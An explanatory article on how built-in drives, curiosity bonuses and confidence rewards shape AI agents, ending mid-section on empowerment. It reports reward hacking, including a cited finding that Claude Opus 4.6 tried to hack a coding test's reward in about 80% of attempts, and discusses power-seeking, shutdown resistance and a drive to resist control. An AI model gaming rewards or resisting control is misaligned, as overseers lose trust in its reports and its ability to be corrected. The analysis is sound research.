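# Alignment risks of giving AI agents built-in drives and emotion states

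## Drives, valence and the code around a language model

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps. It takes in information, picks an action, and uses the result to pick the next one. Most agents get their motivation from outside, as an instruction from a user or a score from a developer. Some developers also build motivation into the agent itself. They may add a bonus for encountering something new, a hunger-like meter that runs down, a mood that shifts with the conversation, or a money balance, with the program ending when it reaches zero. They call these parts drives, needs or emotions, terms borrowed from psychology.

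Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Built-in drives matter to this work because they give an agent something to act on besides its task, and the two can conflict. An agent with a hunger meter might put reducing its hunger ahead of helping the user. It also might not, and some researchers add drives specifically to make agents safer.

### An agent with an energy meter

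At the centre of most current agents is a large language model, a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, the weights, which training sets and ordinary use leaves alone. The *base model* is this trained model without any code around it. (Some researchers reserve the term for a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. For agents the wider sense is more useful.)

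Everything in an agent besides the language model is its *scaffold*, or harness. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines it as the fixed part of an agent outside the weights: the standing instructions, the code that passes the model's commands to tools, and the code that extracts an answer. The term usually covers memory too.

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes the loop in which the scaffold, the code around the model, calls the model. At each step, the scaffold assembles a text from the user's request, the latest observation and a summary of earlier steps. The model continues that text with some reasoning and a command. The scaffold runs the command, appends the result and calls the model again. When the model's output contains no command, the loop ends and the user gets the answer.

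Suppose the developer adds a variable called energy that starts at 100. Each model call subtracts one point, a "recharge" action restores some, and the scaffold ends the run when energy reaches zero. Before each call, the scaffold writes the current value into the prompt, for example "energy: 12 of 100". Perhaps ten lines of code are enough for this complete *drive module*, an explicit part that stores or computes a motivation and feeds it into learning or action choice.

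An energy level written into the prompt leaves the network unchanged, so it matters only if the model writes something different after "energy: 12 of 100" than after "energy: 90 of 100". It probably will, because human writing is full of people, animals and game characters who behave differently when they are running out of something. *TerraLingua* (2026) applies this idea in a grid world where language-model agents gather and trade energy to stay alive.

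### Needs, moods and rewards

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) defines a *drive* as the influence that determines whether current behaviour continues, stops or changes. This definition is broad enough to cover both a bacterium and the ten lines of code above.

A *homeostatic need* is a narrower term for a quantity that the agent tries to keep within a range. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) gives each such variable a preferred range and adds a penalty for leaving it, weighted by the variable's importance. If the range is 40 to 60, a reading of 50 incurs no penalty, 12 is 28 too low, and 95 is 35 too high. An agent that maximizes its charge always has a reason to get more, while an agent with this range has, in principle, no reason to go above 60, although it could still stockpile against a later shortage. The energy meter in the example has no upper limit. It is a *survival budget*,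 a balance that falls as the agent acts and stops the agent when it reaches zero.

These ideas are decades older than language models. Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory, which his group at the University of Bamberg has developed for over forty years, models needs as storage tanks. *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022) explains that each tank has a current value and a set value, and that a gap between them triggers goal-directed behaviour. Joscha Bach's software architecture MicroPsi implemented the theory, with needs for food, water, affiliation, competence and certainty. Ron Sun's CLARION pairs implicit drives such as hunger with explicit goals such as finding food. Its built-in drives are modelled on human psychology and include fairness, curiosity, dominance and "autonomy", a drive to resist control by others. A designer who copies human motivation wholesale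 therefore also copies a drive to resist control. Affective computing, a field that Rosalind Picard named in the 1990s, added programs that recognize, express and simulate emotion.

*Valence* is a value for how good or bad a state counts as for the agent. The term does not imply that the agent feels anything. In MicroPsi, as Bach describes in *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*, a need produces a positive signal when it moves toward its target and a negative signal when it moves away. An agent whose energy rises from 12 to 20 therefore gets positive valence even though its energy is still far below the target. Bach also gives each need a decay rate, so it drifts from its target even when nothing happens and can never be permanently satisfied. Survival is not on Bach's list of needs. The agent stays alive as a by-product of looking after food, water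 and bodily integrity.

*Arousal* is how activated or reactive the agent is, whether the cause is good or bad. Particular systems bend the word. Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, describes a scaffold that tries to keep chatbots calm under provocation. A small model rates each incoming message for intensity *I*, from 0 to 1, and valence *v*, from −1 to +1. The scaffold then computes

P = I × max(0, −v)

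and raises arousal in proportion to P, minus a constant decay. A heated but friendly message (*I* = 0.9, *v* = +0.5) adds nothing. An equally heated hostile one (*v* = −0.5) gives P = 0.45, and repeated attacks add up. When arousal gets high enough, the scaffold instructs the model to respond to the evidence and not mirror the hostility. It also lowers the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Valence here describes a message, where in MicroPsi it describes a change in a need, so results about "valence" in one system may not carry over to another.

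*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026), a descendant of the Psi line, separates needs, which determine what the agent pursues, from modulators such as valence, which determine how the agent pursues it. The separation may be less clean in operation, because if both reach a language model as sentences in one prompt, a modulator could also change what the agent pursues.

Reward differs from drives and valence. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, a reward is a number that strengthens the behaviour leading to it. *Extrinsic reward* is given for the outcome the designer wants, such as reaching the exit of a maze. *Intrinsic reward* comes from the agent's own state or learning, such as a bonus for entering an unfamiliar room. Developers commonly add the two, as in r = r_ext + β·r_int, and choose β to set how much the intrinsic reward counts.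 Reward can also come from meeting a need. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines primary rewards as outcomes that fulfil a physiological need, so food is more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one. The paper proves that, under this definition, seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same objective.

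### Where the motivation sits

An agent can get a motivation from a training reward, from a variable in the code around the model, or from the human text the model was trained on. The developer's options for dealing with it depend on its source.

**A training reward changes the weights.** The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* says that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". An agent trained with a curiosity bonus won't necessarily pursue the bonus itself, but it will learn whatever habits earned the bonus and keep them after the developer deletes the bonus code. Training can build skills that prompting can't, but it is hard to control which habits it produces, and afterwards no variable shows how strong the resulting drives are.

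A reward meant for one part of a model's behaviour can spread to other parts. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that training for an optional "Nerdy" personality gave unusually high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* recounts how a feedback loop in training carried the habit into other modes. The habit was harmless, and it came from training a personality rather than a drive.

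**A scaffold variable changes what the model reads, or which actions go through, while the agent runs.** The weights stay as they were. A developer can log the variable, set it to 12 or 90 and rerun, or remove it. Sharma's controller contains no randomness, so anyone with the log of its inputs can recompute its state exactly. What the variable cannot do is teach the model anything or make it comply with a sentence. (A temperature limit or a blocked action needs no compliance.)

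The wording used to describe a state in the prompt matters a good deal. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), when a simulated hormone called cortisol passes a threshold, the code adds "I feel a strong sense of guilt" to the prompt, followed by an impulse to put the mistake right. This text is about as much an instruction as a description of a state. If the agent then makes amends, it may be because of the wording rather than the simulated hormone.

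**A learned representation is already in the base model.** To predict human text well, a model has to represent the fear, hunger and ambition of the people it reads about. Researchers can find some of these concepts as directions in the model's internal activity, called emotion vectors. Developers did not write these vectors and cannot remove them by editing the scaffold. The vectors are plausibly also why a scaffold variable affects the model's behavior, since the scaffold stores only a number, such as 12, and the reaction to it comes from the model's weights.

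One shortcut is to skip testing the agent and ask the base model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against relying on this because a model inside a scaffold receives inputs that differ greatly in scale and complexity from a questionnaire. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and the question as open. That seems right, and the uncertainty is reason enough to test the whole agent.

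### Reward hacking, goal misgeneralization and power-seeking

*Reward hacking* is scoring well in a way the designer did not want. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a simulated boat that scored very well by circling to collect power-ups instead of finishing its race. The score was a poor measure of racing. Every intrinsic reward adds another imperfect measure of what the designer wants.

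In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent learns the wrong goal even though the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the standard example, a video game called CoinRun in which the agent is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, agents often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles competently. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting but behave in a way that fits some other goal, so an agent that merely gets stuck does not qualify.

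In one experiment, Shah and colleagues found behavior similar to what people worry a survival drive would cause. The agent earned a point for each apple and lost one when a monster hit it. Shields protected it but earned nothing. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always around, then tested it for 200 steps. Once most of the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not have this problem.

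A language model can overlearn a pattern from its prompt alone, without any change to its weights. Shah and colleagues also gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknowns, in which it had to ask for the missing values. When then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" A scaffold that fills the prompt with past episodes could in principle produce the same kind of error. A scaffold that adds only a line stating the agent's energy level gives the model much less to overlearn.

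*Power-seeking* is acquiring or protecting resources, options or continued operation beyond what the task needs. An agent asked to rename some files is seeking power if it grants itself administrator rights in case they are useful later. *The Shadow Self* (2026), a study of language-model agents, defines power-seeking more narrowly as expanding influence or permissions beyond what the operator intended, and treats resistance to shutdown as a separate motive.

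Power-seeking is a kind of behaviour, whereas reward hacking and goal misgeneralization are ways that an agent's behaviour can come to differ from what its designer intended. The circling boat hacked its reward without gaining power over anything. An agent might seek power because its reward is bad, because it learned its goal badly, or because most goals are easier to reach with more options. Drive modules also make it less clear what counts as "beyond what the task needs". If the developer stops the agent when its energy reaches zero, gathering some energy is part of the task. Gathering more when it already has 95 out of 100, or taking it from another user's program, is harder to justify.

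### Why developers add drives

The oldest practical reason to give an agent a built-in drive is to help it explore. If a maze gives a reward only at the exit, an agent moving at random may never get there, and training has no successful behavior to reinforce. A bonus for entering new rooms gives the agent rewards to learn from along the way.

Drives are also used in simulations of people, because a character who never gets hungry or runs out of money has little reason to do one thing before another. *TerraLingua* contrasts its agents' scarce energy and limited lifespans with earlier simulations in which actions had few consequences, and reports that the agents developed cooperative norms and a division of labour.

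Shkolnikov wants AI agents to have initiative. In today's agents, a schedule starts the work, a checker accepts it and a stopping rule ends it, and people write most of that logic by hand. An "artificial id" would take over part of it. The supporting experiment is small. It simulates a bacterium whose controller has twenty parameters and receives no reward. Controllers near food last longer because their internal clock runs twenty times more slowly there, and mutated copies of surviving controllers replace the expired ones. In one version of the simulation, selection produced a constant backward push that kept the body just inside the food zone without using the sensors to steer, although a hand-built steering controller did better. The experiment therefore produced both useful behaviour and an exploit without a stated objective. It included no language model, so it doesn't show what such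 a drive would do when coupled to one.

Others hope that drives will make models more creative. *The Missing Drive* starts from the psychologist Teresa Amabile's theory that creative work needs skill, suitable thinking processes and intrinsic motivation, and looks for mechanisms that could serve as motivation in a language model. Its candidates range from personas in the prompt to creativity rewards in training, two of the places where a motivation can be added. Franceschelli and Musolesi note that the most creative outputs still depend on careful prompting, which suggests that much of the impulse currently comes from the user.

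### With and without the module

When an agent with a built-in drive misbehaves, that is only weak evidence against the drive, because agents without one misbehave too. Rogero cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack its reward in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one coding test. To blame a drive module, one has to compare the agent's rate of misbehavior with the rate in agents that lack the module.

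Sharma's study has the right basic design. It runs the same models through the same scripted conversations with and without the controller, and judge models rated the regulated version calmer in 15 of 16 pairings of model and judge. But the version without the controller also lacked the calming instructions, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the changing arousal variable from that of a fixed instruction to stay calm. Sharma plans to test this in follow-up work. A fair trial of the energy meter needs a similar extra condition, such as a prompt that always reads "energy: 12 of 100" whatever the agent does.

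A meter that is harmless in an agent without memory may be harmful in one that can remember and plan. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests for such interactions by switching five scaffold components, including memory and planning, on and off in all 32 combinations. Adding a drive module as a sixth component would double the count to 64. Testing a training reward requires training one model with the bonus and another without it, because removing the bonus after training leaves the weights unchanged.

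An experiment can test whether adding the drive module raises the rate of harmful behaviour when the starting model, the task and the rest of the scaffold stay the same.

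## Curiosity and confidence as training rewards

Video games are useful for testing a curiosity bonus because they have built-in scores. Researchers can train the same agent with and without the bonus, then use the score to see whether the bonus improved its play or only changed what it did.

### Rewarding wrong predictions

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues trained agents to find a vest in a nine-room maze built from the game Doom. An agent got one point for reaching the vest and no other reward. From the farthest starting room, the shortest route takes about 350 steps, far too many to complete by choosing actions at random.

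The researchers therefore added a bonus for surprise. In the simplest version, a network predicts the next screen image and the agent earns a bonus proportional to the error. But much of what moves on a screen is unpredictable and irrelevant, like the leaves in a breeze that Pathak and colleagues use as an example. No network will ever predict where each leaf goes, so an agent could keep earning the bonus indefinitely by watching them.

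Their fix was to predict only what has something to do with the agent. One network, φ, compresses each image s_t into a list of 288 numbers, φ(s_t). A second network takes the lists from two consecutive images and guesses which action a_t the agent took in between. Training φ to support that guess makes it keep information about walls and doors, which shift when the agent moves, and lets it drop the leaves. A third network takes φ(s_t) and the action and predicts the next list, φ̂(s_{t+1}). The bonus is the squared error of this prediction, scaled by a constant η:

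r_int = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

All three networks keep learning while the agent plays. A corridor that the agent has walked down many times becomes predictable and stops producing reward, so the agent gets more reward by trying the next door.

When the vest was 270 steps away, only agents with the bonus reached it, and they did so in every run. At 350 steps, only the full method succeeded, in two of three runs (66%). With the filter, the agent still got a perfect score when the researchers replaced 40% of the image with white noise, while a version that predicted raw pixels struggled. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on curiosity alone crossed more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, possibly because dying early meant seeing less that was new.

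### The noisy TV

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with a curiosity bonus as the only reward. The agents outscored a random player in 70 to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the researchers computed the bonus. Even with the "game over" signal hidden, agents avoided dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. This behavior looks like a survival drive, but it came from curiosity alone.

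Curiosity conflicted with the designer's goal in other games. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, a post about this line of work, describes a Pong agent that tried to prolong the game against the computer instead of winning it.

The agent could not control the white noise in the Doom maze. Burda and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the agent could produce the noise itself. They built another nine-room maze, started the agent in the room farthest from the goal, and gave it one point for getting there. Agents trained on that point alone did not find the goal in any trial, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a TV to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. The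 evidence consists of learning curves, averaged over three runs by default, so it supports the existence of the problem better than any estimate of its size.

The filter from the Doom experiment probably doesn't help here. A changed channel is a sign that the agent pressed the button, so a network trained to guess the agent's actions has to keep track of the TV.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, mention a programmer who ran into the noisy TV problem with the bushes in Pokémon. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) proposes correcting for this by estimating how much of the prediction error comes from randomness that no learning can remove. In its grid-world test, a noisy TV greatly reduced the number of places an ordinary curious agent visited but hardly affected the agent with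 this correction.

### Why the agent stays at the screen

Suppose a goal gives a reward of 10 and the agent reaches it on its fifth step. With a discount of 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, so the goal is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56 at the start. A screen that gives a bonus of 1 on every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The agent therefore stays at the screen, which is the correct choice under the reward its designer wrote.

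If the bonus instead shrinks with each visit, to 1/√n on the nth, staying forever is worth about 4.5 (1 + 0.9/√2 + 0.81/√3 + …), so the agent leaves.

The agent's best plan is still to watch the screen for two steps before walking to the goal, provided the walk itself gives no bonus. Delaying the goal by one step reduces its value by 0.656, or a tenth, while the first two looks at the screen give bonuses of 1 and 0.71. A third look would give only 0.58. If the visit count carries over to the next episode, the agent goes straight to the goal.

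A constant bonus would also be safe if the designer kept it below 0.656 per step. But that threshold depends on the goal's distance and reward, and people mostly use exploration bonuses before anyone has found the goal. The exact size of the bonus matters less if it fades. Prediction error is supposed to fade as the predictor learns, but the TV prevents this because each new picture is as hard to predict as the last.

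### Montezuma's Revenge and the skulls

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tried to restore the fading by giving the predictor a question that always has a learnable answer. They took a neural network f with random weights and froze it. It turns each screen image x into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. A second network, f̂, with adjustable weights θ, learns to reproduce those numbers on the images the agent has seen. The bonus is the remaining error:

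r_int = ‖f̂(x; θ) − f(x)‖²

Neural networks do better on inputs that resemble their training data, so the predictor's error is large for unfamiliar images and shrinks with repetition. The researchers tested this on handwritten digits by training the predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on that digit fell as the number of examples rose. Random network distillation (RND) doesn't predict what happens next, so a coin flip or an unreliable controller can't keep the error high by itself. OpenAI's post describes the method as immune to the noisy-TV problem. That may be a little strong, since a screen that kept showing images unlike any before would still generate reward until the predictor caught up.

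The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of keys, doors and traps where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Burda and colleagues compared RND with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation, and with no bonus, on this and five other games with rare rewards. Most of their experiments ran for about two billion frames. The final mean scores were:

| Game | No bonus | Next-step prediction bonus | RND bonus | Average human |
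|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the older kind of curiosity was worse than no curiosity. The trained agent went back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to repeat the previous action at random moments, a standard way to stop agents from memorizing a sequence of moves. An agent at a doorway therefore could never learn to predict whether its next step would take it through, which made the doorway an unintended noisy TV.

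RND avoided the doorway and often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. Once the agent had collected the rewards it could get reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls". They suggest that these moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

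The researchers' decision to let the curiosity reward continue past "game over" may have contributed. They argued that an agent whose future bonus ends at death would become too cautious. With this design, dying reduced the curiosity reward only by sending the agent back to early rooms it already knew. That was enough to make agents avoid death in the 54-environment study, but apparently not enough to keep them away from the skull here.

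The observation comes from watching the agents and includes no counts of deaths or lost points. The agent had already collected what it reliably could, so the dancing may have done little harm, but the same habit would be worse in a robot.

Results on Montezuma's Revenge also make bonuses look better than they are. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021) compared several bonuses across the whole Atari collection and found that performance on this game was anticorrelated with performance on the rest. On the other hard exploration games, the bonuses did about as well as taking an occasional random action, and in one case worse.

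### Bonuses that cancel out

Extra rewards caused problems before deep learning, and Forbes and colleagues recount two cases from the 1990s. Researchers rewarded a soccer robot for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate. A simulated bicycle rewarded for moving toward a goal learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward during the part of each loop when it was heading toward the goal.

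Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing what the best behaviour is. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, in any way at all. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. Moving to a state with higher potential earns a reward and moving back costs one. The theorem is that every optimal policy (rule for choosing actions) with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round.

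The proof comes down to adding up the extra rewards along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel. The second contributes +γ²Φ(s₂) and the third −γ²Φ(s₂), which also cancel, and the pattern continues until only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains after N steps. The first of these terms shrinks to zero in a task that never ends, and the designer can set the final potential to zero in a task that does. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on the agent's starting state and not on its actions.

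Suppose the screen from the earlier example has a potential of 5 and every other place has a potential of 0. Walking up to the screen earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Each further step in front of it earns 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, and if the agent stays forever, those losses add up to −4.5 after discounting. If it leaves on the next step, it loses 5, which is also 4.5 after one step of discounting. The screen can still attract the agent, but no visit earns a net reward.

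Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another explanation of why this is harmless. Many agents learn by updating Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved that adding potential-based rewards leads to the same learning updates as starting the agent with different Q-values. The extra reward amounts to an initial guess about which states are good, and experience then corrects that guess.

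Ordinary curiosity bonuses don't have this form. They are usually zero or positive, and nothing cancels them when the agent leaves a state, so the agent can gain reward by going round in a circle. They also depend on everything the agent has seen so far, while Φ depends only on the current state. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that such rewards may therefore change which policy is optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that their form is necessary, because any other kind of added reward can lead to worse behaviour in some environment, though not in every one. The 1/√n bonus doesn't have this form, and in the worked example it delayed the agent by two steps.

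### Taking the bonus back at the end

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to give almost any curiosity bonus the same guarantee. The agent receives its bonuses F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on as usual until the last step of the episode. It then pays them all back, with interest to make up for the discounting. For an episode of N steps the final adjustment is

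−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

Measured from the start of the episode, each later deduction exactly cancels its bonus. The agent can still learn from the bonuses because the deductions come so late. Forbes and colleagues consider this delay an advantage because it makes it hard for the agent to discover that exploring gains it nothing overall. A second version also subtracts the average bonus at every step, so that the agent doesn't learn to associate the end of an episode with a huge loss.

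They tested the method in a small grid where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for entering a square was a constant divided by the number of visits in that episode. At the highest bonus setting, agents with the plain bonus settled after 6.07 million training steps and then needed 62 steps on average to reach the goal. Agents with the averaged version of the repair settled after 1.26 million and needed 51 steps. Agents with no bonus never learned the task in these runs, nor did agents with the repair but no averaging. At the lowest setting, the agent with no bonus ended up with the shortest route, though it learned more slowly.

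In a second task, which involved walking along the edge of a cliff, RND kept the agent from ever reaching the goal, while an agent with the repaired version did as well as one with no bonus. Forbes and colleagues point out that this world was too small to need exploration, and that they chose RND partly because it suited the task badly.

The proof holds only if each bonus does not depend on what the agent does later. This is true of RND and of the bonus of Pathak and colleagues, but not of empowerment, which measures an agent's influence over its future.

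The repair then failed on Montezuma's Revenge, the game that had made curiosity bonuses famous. When Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it there in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, the agents never scored a point. The repair subtracts each bonus at the end of the episode, scaled up to offset discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode becomes a penalty of about 23,000 at the end, which overwhelms everything else the agent could learn. Subtracting each bonus after one step avoids this growth, but those agents still scored below agents trained with plain RND.

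They also tried the simplest remedy, gradually reducing the bonus to zero by the halfway point of training. Agents did well at first, but their scores dropped rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

Forbes and colleagues propose a replacement that keeps separate estimates of future score and future bonus, and adjusts the bonus only where it would otherwise change which actions look best. Every version they tested beat the earlier repairs over 20 runs, and one that phased the correction in gradually also beat plain RND. The guarantee now depends on good estimates and on training settling into a stable policy, so it is weaker in practice than the 1999 guarantee, which relied on the bonuses cancelling out.

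### Training a language model on its own confidence

Language models can train on internal rewards too. To teach a model to reason, developers usually have it attempt a maths problem several times. A program compares each result with the known answer, and training reinforces the attempts that match. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Intuitor, a method that rewards the model for being confident instead of for matching a known answer.

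A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Intuitor's reward, *self-certainty*, measures how far these probabilities are from being all equal, averaged over the answer:

self-certainty(o | q) = (1/|o|) × Σᵢ KL(U ‖ pᵢ) = −(1/(|o| × |V|)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log(|V| × pᵢ(j))

Here q is the question, o is the answer, |o| is the answer's length in tokens, |V| is the vocabulary size, pᵢ(j) is the model's probability for token j at position i, and U gives every token the same probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ.

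If the vocabulary has only two tokens, a model that gives each a probability of 50% has a self-certainty of 0. The score rises to 0.51 at 90% and 10%, 1.61 at 99% and 1%, and 2.76 at 99.9% and 0.1%. It has no upper limit, and its formula doesn't include the correct answer.

For each problem, the model writes seven answers. Intuitor subtracts the group's average self-certainty from each answer's self-certainty and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with above-average self-certainty more likely and the others less likely. A small penalty limits how far the model drifts from the original.

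Zhao and colleagues used Intuitor to train Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion weights, on 7,500 maths problems without an answer key. Its accuracy on MATH500, a test of similar problems, rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% when the same training used an answer key. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the Intuitor model's score rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the score of the model trained with the answer key fell to 8.5%.

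This works because models tend to be more confident when they are right, so rewarding confidence mostly reinforces good attempts. It can also bring out abilities the model already has. The clearest sign of this is a smaller model with 1.5 billion weights, whose score on a set of grade-school problems rose from 0.2% to 71.1%. Before this training, the model tended to produce repetitive text, so a large part of the gain probably came from learning to write out a coherent solution rather than from learning arithmetic.

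### How a confidence reward can go wrong

The same loop reinforces a mistake when the model is confidently wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested a variant that rewards each answer for agreeing with the most common answer in the group. It also reached 63.6% on MATH500, as good as training with the answer key, but a model that answered "0" to every question would get the full reward. Suppose three of the seven attempts give the right answer and the other four share the same wrong one. Training then rewards the wrong answer, and next time perhaps five attempts will give it. Once all seven agree, they all get the same reward, so training favors none of them and the mistake stays in place.

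Self-certainty has a different weakness. It is averaged over tokens, so easy text can raise the score. An answer with 100 tokens of difficult reasoning at a self-certainty of 10, followed by 900 tokens of boilerplate at 20, would average 19, while the reasoning alone would score 10. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that self-certainty favours long answers less than other confidence measures do, but the 3B model's answers still grew significantly longer under Intuitor than when it was trained with the answer key. The researchers interpret the extra text as more detailed reasoning, and the accuracy gains suggest that a good part of it was. Length alone doesn't show whether text is reasoning or padding, so anyone running this kind of training for longer should read the answers as well as score them.

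Intuitor's reward also doesn't fade, whereas a curiosity reward for exploring a maze corridor disappears once the agent has learned the corridor. Intuitor compares the confidence scores of answers within a group and divides by the spread of those scores, so tiny differences still count in full when the model is almost equally confident in all seven answers. The main limit on this is the penalty for drifting from the original model. For a run on programming problems, Zhao and colleagues doubled that penalty, cut the learning rate to a third and stopped after 50 updates. The resulting model scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, the same as the one trained on maths.

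### Novelty bonuses for reasoning

Unlike self-certainty, which rewards text that a language model finds predictable, a curiosity bonus would reward text that it finds surprising. The bonus is attractive for the same reason as in the Doom maze. A model that never finds a correct solution to a hard problem gets no reward for correctness, and more varied attempts might produce one.

Text generation makes the noisy-TV problem worse. Burda and colleagues warned in the curiosity study that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making progress. A language model normally picks its tokens partly at random, so if it earned a bonus for improbable tokens, it could collect that bonus by rambling, without any outside source of noise.

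The size of the bonus matters here much as it did with the screen. If a correct answer earns 1 and each surprising token earns 0.01, a wrong answer with 1,000 surprising tokens earns 10. Capping the total bonus at 0.2 per answer prevents any wrong answer from outscoring a right one.

The cap would not keep the bonus's influence small on every problem, though, if the training compares answers within a group as Intuitor does. When all seven attempts are wrong, their rewards differ only in the bonuses, and dividing by the spread of the rewards scales those differences up to full strength. Novelty alone would then steer the model on the hardest problems, which are also the ones for which a developer would want a novelty bonus. SEED-GRPO, a method Zhao and colleagues list among related work, still scores answers against an answer key and uses the variety in meaning among the model's answers only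 to adjust the updates, which looks like a safer use of such a signal.

### Hacking, misgeneralization or distraction

Most of the failures in games are reward hacking. In the worked example, staying at the constant-bonus screen is the best plan under the reward as written, so more training would only make the agent better at staying. The agent moving between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge is also reward hacking, because Burda and colleagues saw this behavior in agents that had finished learning. In the TV maze, a milder case, some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. "Distraction" seems like the right word for them, since the TV slowed them down but did not replace the goal. A language model that pads its answers or agrees on a wrong one to raise its score would be hacking its reward.

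The training reward itself was at fault in these cases, so they are not examples of goal misgeneralization. An agent that seeks novelty while training rewards novelty is doing what it was trained to do. The more interesting question is whether it keeps seeking novelty after the bonus is removed.

Pathak and colleagues found some evidence that exploration can outlast the curiosity bonus that trained it, at least in familiar-looking surroundings. They trained a Mario agent on the first level with curiosity alone, froze its weights and ran it on the third level. It covered an average distance of 319 there, against 12 for an agent trained from scratch on that level. On the second level, which looks different from the first, it covered only 32.

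The habit can also disappear quickly. When the agent kept training on the third level, it got stuck at a hard spot and ran out of new things to see. The bonus fell to almost nothing, and the average distance dropped from 319 to 98. In the fade-out experiment by Forbes and colleagues, the agent's useful play also declined along with its bonus. In Doom, however, agents that trained first on curiosity and then on finding the vest learned faster and did better than agents that trained on both from the start. Whether a habit survives seems to depend on whether the weights keep changing and whether the habit helps earn the new reward.

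These experiments all studied useful habits. To test for a harmful one, researchers could take an RND agent that dances with skulls, switch off the bonus, freeze the weights, and count how often the agent approaches dangerous objects in rooms it has never seen. An agent trained without the bonus would be the control. If the first agent still sought out danger, and did so skilfully, it would have a misgeneralized goal that removing the bonus had not fixed.

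A similar test would work for Intuitor, with the answer-key model as the control. The two models had the same starting weights, problems and settings, so a difference between them can be traced to the reward.

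## Agents rewarded for keeping their options open

Developers can reward an agent for how much it could do next, whether or not it does it, rather than for novelty. The usual measure of this is *empowerment*. Of all the built-in drives, seeking empowerment is the closest to seeking power.

### Measuring control in bits

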